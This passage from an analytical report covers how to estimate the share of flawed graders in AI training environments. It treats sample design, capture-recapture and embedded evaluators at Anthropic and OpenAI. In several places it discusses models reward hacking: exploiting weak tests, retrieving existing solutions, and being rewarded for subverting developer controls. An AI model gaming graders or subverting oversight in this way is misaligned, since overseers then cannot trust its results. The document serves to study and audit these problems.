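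Zhang and colleagues give some support to the opposite reading, that public rates are a lower bound. They write that training data "receives coarser checks" than benchmarks, since common training methods drop tasks based on pass rate, without any review of the tests. If flaws survived human screening in SWE-bench Verified, a similar collection that nobody screened should have more. This argument is good for developers that rely on pass rates alone, but weaker for Anthropic, which says it reviews all its environments. Rajan also calls the R2E-Gym rate a lower bound, but only for R2E-Gym itself.

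The mismatch between bug reports and tests carries over to private environments built from mined code, so the public rates are of some use there. They may be no guide at all to a mix made up mostly of simulated applications and office tasks graded against rubrics. One faulty template or reward model in such a mix can affect thousands of tasks, and an average over GitHub projects can't predict whether a developer has one.

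A large training mix probably contains parts that fit different readings. The fair-proxy reading best suits newly mined coding tasks, while older environments that a developer has repeatedly repaired may well have a lower flaw rate than any benchmark. For generated applications, we can learn little from the public coding rates except that careful people miss flaws.

### Common errors

- Quoting 59.4% as the flaw rate of coding tasks, or even of SWE-bench Verified, when it covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI selected. Rajan describes it as a share of "failed tasks", which is closer but still loose, because o3 could have solved some of them in some of its runs.
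- Adding overlapping categories. About half of Zhang and colleagues' false-rejection verdicts involve behaviour that the description didn't ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth. Added together, these come to roughly 110% of the flawed tasks.
- Mixing units. If 10% of one developer's environments and 30% of a benchmark's tasks are flawed, it doesn't follow that the developer's collection is three times as clean. Units can also clash within one formula. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines AI judges of customer-transaction agents, combines a sensitivity for patterns of error with a flagged rate for conversation turns. It therefore presents its correction only as an order of magnitude.
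- Treating a flaw as proof that a model exploited it. In Zhang and colleagues' training runs, the 57 flawed tasks that the model had never solved supplied 11.1% of the groups but only 0.9% of those with mixed results. The opposite inference fails too, because a model can cheat on a task with sound tests. The Qwen team found that a model retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of its rollouts, and 72.3% of those passed, compared with 60.0% overall.

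## What evidence would settle the true share

A random sample of tasks from a real training mix would replace most of the assumptions in the calculation above. It would take a few hundred tasks and reviewers who don't work for the developer. The reviewers would apply the same protocol to the private tasks and to a public benchmark, so that any difference in flaw rates came from the tasks and not from how closely the reviewers checked them.

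### Drawing the sample

The reviewers would pick a single training run, because a developer may repair its environments before the next one. They would draw the sample themselves from the log of rollouts rather than from a list of tasks. A task with 640 rollouts is ten times as likely to be drawn from that log as a task with 64, so the sample matches use in training without further weighting. Drawing only from groups of rollouts with mixed results would restrict the sample to tasks that changed the model's weights. In the invented mix of ten environments, sampling from the task list would give a flawed share of about 60%, and sampling from the mixed-result groups would give about 33%.

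A simple random draw might include very few office tasks, or very few from one vendor. The reviewers would therefore split the mix by domain and source, sample each part separately and weight the results by each part's share of the rollouts. Suppose coding gets 50% of the rollouts, office work 30% and mathematics 20%, and the reviewers find flaws in 15%, 30% and 5% of 100 tasks from each. The overall rate is

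0.5 × 15% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 17.5%

In these invented results, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points for the whole mix but 9 points for office work alone. A developer that wants a precise rate for each domain needs a full-sized sample from each.

### How many tasks

To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the reviewers need

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

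Estimating a flaw rate near 20% with a 5-point margin of error takes 246 independent tasks. Detecting a difference between two collections takes fewer if their flaw rates are far apart. If one has a flaw rate of 10% and the other 30%, about 62 tasks from each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 20% and 30%, it takes about 294 from each.

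All these sample sizes must be larger if the tasks are related. With five tasks from each template and a correlation of 0.5 within templates, the design effect is 3, so the required sample rises from 246 tasks to 738. Sampling one task per template avoids this increase, although a fault in the pipeline that produced all the templates could still cause related flaws across them.

Some tasks will also fail to give a result. Four of the 20 tasks in Rajan's R2E-Gym sample gave none, because one run hit an error and three of the wrong patches did not apply. The rate was 25% for the other 16, but for all 20 it could be anywhere from 20%, if the missing four were sound, to 40%, if they were all hackable. Reviewers should therefore draw extra tasks and report every task that gave no result, since a task that won't run may be flawed for the same reason.

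Cost is not much of an obstacle. Rajan spent $6.04 on model use for the SWE-bench Verified audit and $8.29 for R2E-Gym. Human review would cost far more, but if five engineers each spent three hours on each task at $100 an hour, 246 tasks would cost $369,000, still very little compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year.

### What the reviewers would need to see

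Reviewers need at least the instruction and the grader, because most false rejections come from a mismatch between them. The reference solution lets reviewers check that any test they add is correct. Rollouts show solutions the reviewers would not have thought of, and the rewards show which of those solutions the grader accepted.

Reviewers also need a working copy of the environment so they can run alternative solutions and wrong ones. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI gave its investigating agents each project's code because nearby code often makes clear what a vague instruction means. A reviewer who sees only the task's text might call it unfair when any programmer on the project would know what to do. Reviewers should form their own view of each task before seeing any automated analysis, as OpenAI's engineers did.

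With rollouts and rewards, the reviewers could measure the conflict rate as well as the flaw rate. For each sampled task, they would compare the average reward for rollouts that obeyed the instruction with the average for those that broke it. This would identify tasks whose tests are sound but which still give higher rewards for ignoring a restriction. If every rollout in the log obeyed the instruction, or every one broke it, the reviewers would have to produce rollouts of the other kind themselves and run them through the grader.

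Rajan has come closest to applying one protocol to two collections, with a nearly identical search on a benchmark and a training set. In a single round on each, the rates were 18.4% for the benchmark and 25% for the training set, and Rajan concluded that they were consistent within sampling error. That is correct, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −17 to +30 percentage points. The training set could be much worse or much better than the benchmark, and a study of this size would probably not detect the difference.

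### Measuring what the reviewers miss

The share of tasks that reviewers flag needs correcting for detection errors, which the study can measure, for example by planting tasks with known flaws in the sample without telling the reviewers which they are. If reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted tasks, their sensitivity is 70%. If they also flag 14% of the real tasks, with no false flags, the corrected rate is 14% / 0.7 = 20%. With only 40 planted tasks, the sensitivity could be from about 55 to 82%, so the corrected rate could be from 17 to 26% before counting the sampling error in the 14%. Planting tasks known to be sound would measure false flags in the same way.

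The planted flaws have to be as hard to spot as real ones. A test changed to demand 5 where the instruction says 4 is easy to notice, while an import of `get_annotation` looks normal. The original versions of environments that a developer has since fixed would work better, and Anthropic should have plenty from its 2026 freeze. Even these would somewhat overstate the share of flaws that reviewers catch, because someone has already found them.

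Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, needs no planted flaws. Two teams review the same tasks separately, and the overlap between their findings shows how much each one misses:

estimated flawed tasks = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

Suppose that in a sample of 246 tasks, team A finds 40 flawed ones, team B finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. Team B has caught 24 of team A's 40, or 60%. If it also catches 60% of all the flawed tasks, its 30 imply a total of 50:

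40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the teams found 46, so they missed about four, and the flaw rate is 50 / 246, or about 20%.

This only works if one team finding a flaw doesn't change the chance that the other team finds it. That is usually false, because some flaws are more obvious than others. Suppose there are 100 flawed tasks, half with obvious flaws that each team catches 90% of the time and half with hidden flaws that each catches 10% of the time. Each team finds 50 and they share about 41, which gives an estimate of 61 instead of 100, because both teams miss most of the hidden flaws. If team A instead specialised in weak tests and team B in unfair ones, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. Estimating each kind of flaw separately, with both teams looking for both kinds, removes part of this problem. False flags also have to be removed first, because the two teams seldom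 share them and they inflate the estimate.

The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro can't serve as a capture-recapture study of the benchmark, because both covered only tasks that OpenAI's filter had already flagged.

Teams that rely on the same AI model would also share its blind spots, and some reliance on models is hard to avoid. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. A reasonable compromise would be for two teams to use models from different developers and have people confirm what the models flag.

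### Weaker evidence, ranked

Without such a study, six other kinds of evidence could narrow the range. They are ordered by how much each could show about the flaw rate in a private training mix.

1. Flag rates with denominators come closest, because they describe the mix itself. A developer would need to publish how many environments and tasks it reviewed, what share of rollouts they supplied, how many had each kind of flaw and how many planted flaws the review caught. Anthropic's "over 10%" gives none of these. Even with all of them, outsiders would have to trust the developer's definition of a flaw, and would learn little about its competitors.
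2. Retired or leaked environments are real private tasks, and anyone who had them could run wrong and alternative solutions through the graders. But a developer may have retired a task because it was broken, and someone who leaks tasks may pick the worst. If a developer released a random tenth of everything it retired, researchers could measure the flaw rate of retired tasks well. The rate among tasks still in use would remain unknown.
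3. Vendors' rejection rates would show how often buyers refuse private tasks on delivery. They would not show how many flawed tasks the buyers accept. A lab could find out by having someone recheck a random hundred accepted tasks.
4. Audits of SWE-bench Pro's non-public splits would test whether keeping tasks private makes a difference. OpenAI notes that the benchmark draws on both public and private repositories. The same people built all of it, so a gap between the splits would be hard to blame on different standards of curation. The result would still describe a coding benchmark, not tasks that a developer had filtered and repaired for training.
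5. Audits of open training sets are the easiest to do and already cover thousands of tasks. More of them would give a firmer starting rate for mined code. They can't show what a developer does to such tasks before using them, which is where much of the uncertainty lies.
6. Training runs that compare repaired with unrepaired tasks measure the harm from flaws and leave their number unknown.

A training comparison could still change how much the unknown share matters. Rajan's proposed next step is to train models on fixed and untouched versions of the same broken tasks with equal compute. Rajan also cites an experiment in which two identical 7-billion-parameter models ended up 35% apart in reward when only the grader's design differed. Academic groups have run small comparisons of audited and original coding tasks, with gains of a few points, but these measured coding ability, not whether the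 model obeyed instructions.

Anthropic's experiment with 80 hackable environments measured misbehaviour, but its main comparison was not with a model trained on repaired versions of the same environments. Anthropic could run that comparison, and could also vary the share of flawed environments in a normal training mix from zero to 30%. Knowing the exact flaw rate would be less urgent if the resulting models behaved alike, but the rate would be one of the most important facts about a training run if behaviour got sharply worse above some share.

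### Who can get inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a finished model shortly before its release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. They could test the model's behavior but not inspect the tasks used to train it. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

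Anthropic has gone further in carrying this out. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive such access. According to NDTV's syndicated report *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Training environments are not among those exclusions, so METR may well be able to read them, but the announced terms don't commit it to sampling them.

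Publication is less certain. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of material too commercially sensitive to share openly. A flaw rate would reveal little, but Anthropic might object to publishing its breakdown by domain and source. METR's October review of the August Risk Report can't supply this evidence because, as Jurkovic and colleagues explain, it came from an earlier engagement without this access.

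Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower jobs. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and Accenture's AI business works on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Accenture would also be an awkward choice for this audit because Anthropic pays for Accenture's assessment and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

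In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors can receive source code and training and evaluation data if their work needs them. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, with access to samples of its training rollouts, saved versions of the model and monitoring records. This access would provide close to the raw material for the proposed study. METR chooses its own priorities within the agreed limits, so it could look at flawed tasks as a cause of the behaviour it finds. But the quoted terms for this run do not specifically mention graders or reference solutions, and OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

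Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support. The first is that training did not reward subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's controls. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI examining these claims. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says they will get relevant code and datasets, along with the results of training runs, including rewards and any available reasoning. That could be nearly everything a flaw audit needs, but the material is selected for relevance to subversion, so a coding test that demands an unstated function name would probably not come up.

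The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks on site studying OpenAI's alignment evaluations, not its training environments. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff may read many transcripts from past training runs, but that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Goodfire, the remaining assessor, analyses the internal workings of models. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment at successive steps of training, according to its *How we measure alignment*, but this measures what models do, not how many tasks have bad graders.

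Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on limits to talking with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved. Interviews would also help an audit of environment flaws, since engineers often know which ones are unreliable.

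Control of the sample matters more for this purpose. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. If a developer withheld a fifth of the sampled tasks and reviewers found flaws in 20% of the rest, the true rate for the sample could be anywhere from 16% to 36%. An audit would need an agreement that lets the developer restrict what reviewers take off its premises, but not which sampled tasks they see.

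All these arrangements are voluntary. The White House Accord, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to OpenAI's scheme, commits companies to independent assessments of safety controls, and a flaw rate would be at most one part of such an assessment. Legal requirements could be harder to refuse, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. If auditors check a company against its own published safety plan, they will examine training environments only where the plan makes a promise about them, such as a maximum flaw rate.

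Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request technical documentation from developers of general-purpose models. The documentation has to cover the training process and how the developer selected and cleaned its data, which could include environments, but it doesn't have to include a count of faulty graders. The Commission can evaluate a model itself in some cases, and it may ask for further information that it needs to check compliance, so a request for an existing internal flaw rate seems possible. The rate would probably stay confidential, and the request would be of little use if the developer had never measured one.

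### Publishing the rate without the tasks

Developers have good reasons to keep the tasks private. The tasks cost a lot to make, and publishing them would show competitors what a company is training for. It would also spoil the tasks, because later models may memorise the answers. Publishing a detailed list of weak graders could do wider damage, because descriptions of cheating methods would end up in the text that future models learn from.

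When tasks are secret, outsiders can't check whether a reviewer judged them correctly. Automated reviews flag some sound tasks, and a percentage alone doesn't show whether people checked the flags. NDTV reports that evaluators and labs have already clashed over information that is both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks.

Reviewing on site and publishing only the counts would largely address both concerns. The reviewers would work on the developer's machines, as Transluce will at OpenAI, and leave with only the numbers of tasks drawn, withheld, checked and found flawed, the overlap between the two teams, and the number of planted flaws they caught. They could publish all their work on the public benchmark, including every verdict and patch, so that outsiders could judge how well the same reviewers did with the same protocol.

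A developer could still swap bad tasks for good ones before the draw. To rule this out, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the rollout log and the task files. A hash is a short code computed from the files, and altering them would change it. The reviewers would pick their random numbers only after the hash was published, then check the files against it on site. The hash would not show whether the log was incomplete from the start, so the reviewers would also compare the log's size with the compute records for the run.

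Transluce's terms with OpenAI suggest two more provisions for an audit agreement. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and an auditor should do the same for every withheld task. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar rule here could keep a flaw rate unpublished until the model's release, or permanently if the model is never released, so the agreement should set a date by which the rate can be published.

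Even the weights of the domains can be sensitive, because they reveal a company's priorities. The reviewers could withhold the weights and publish only the overall rate and each domain's rate. With only two domains, a competitor could work out the weights from those rates, but with three or more, many different sets of weights would usually fit.
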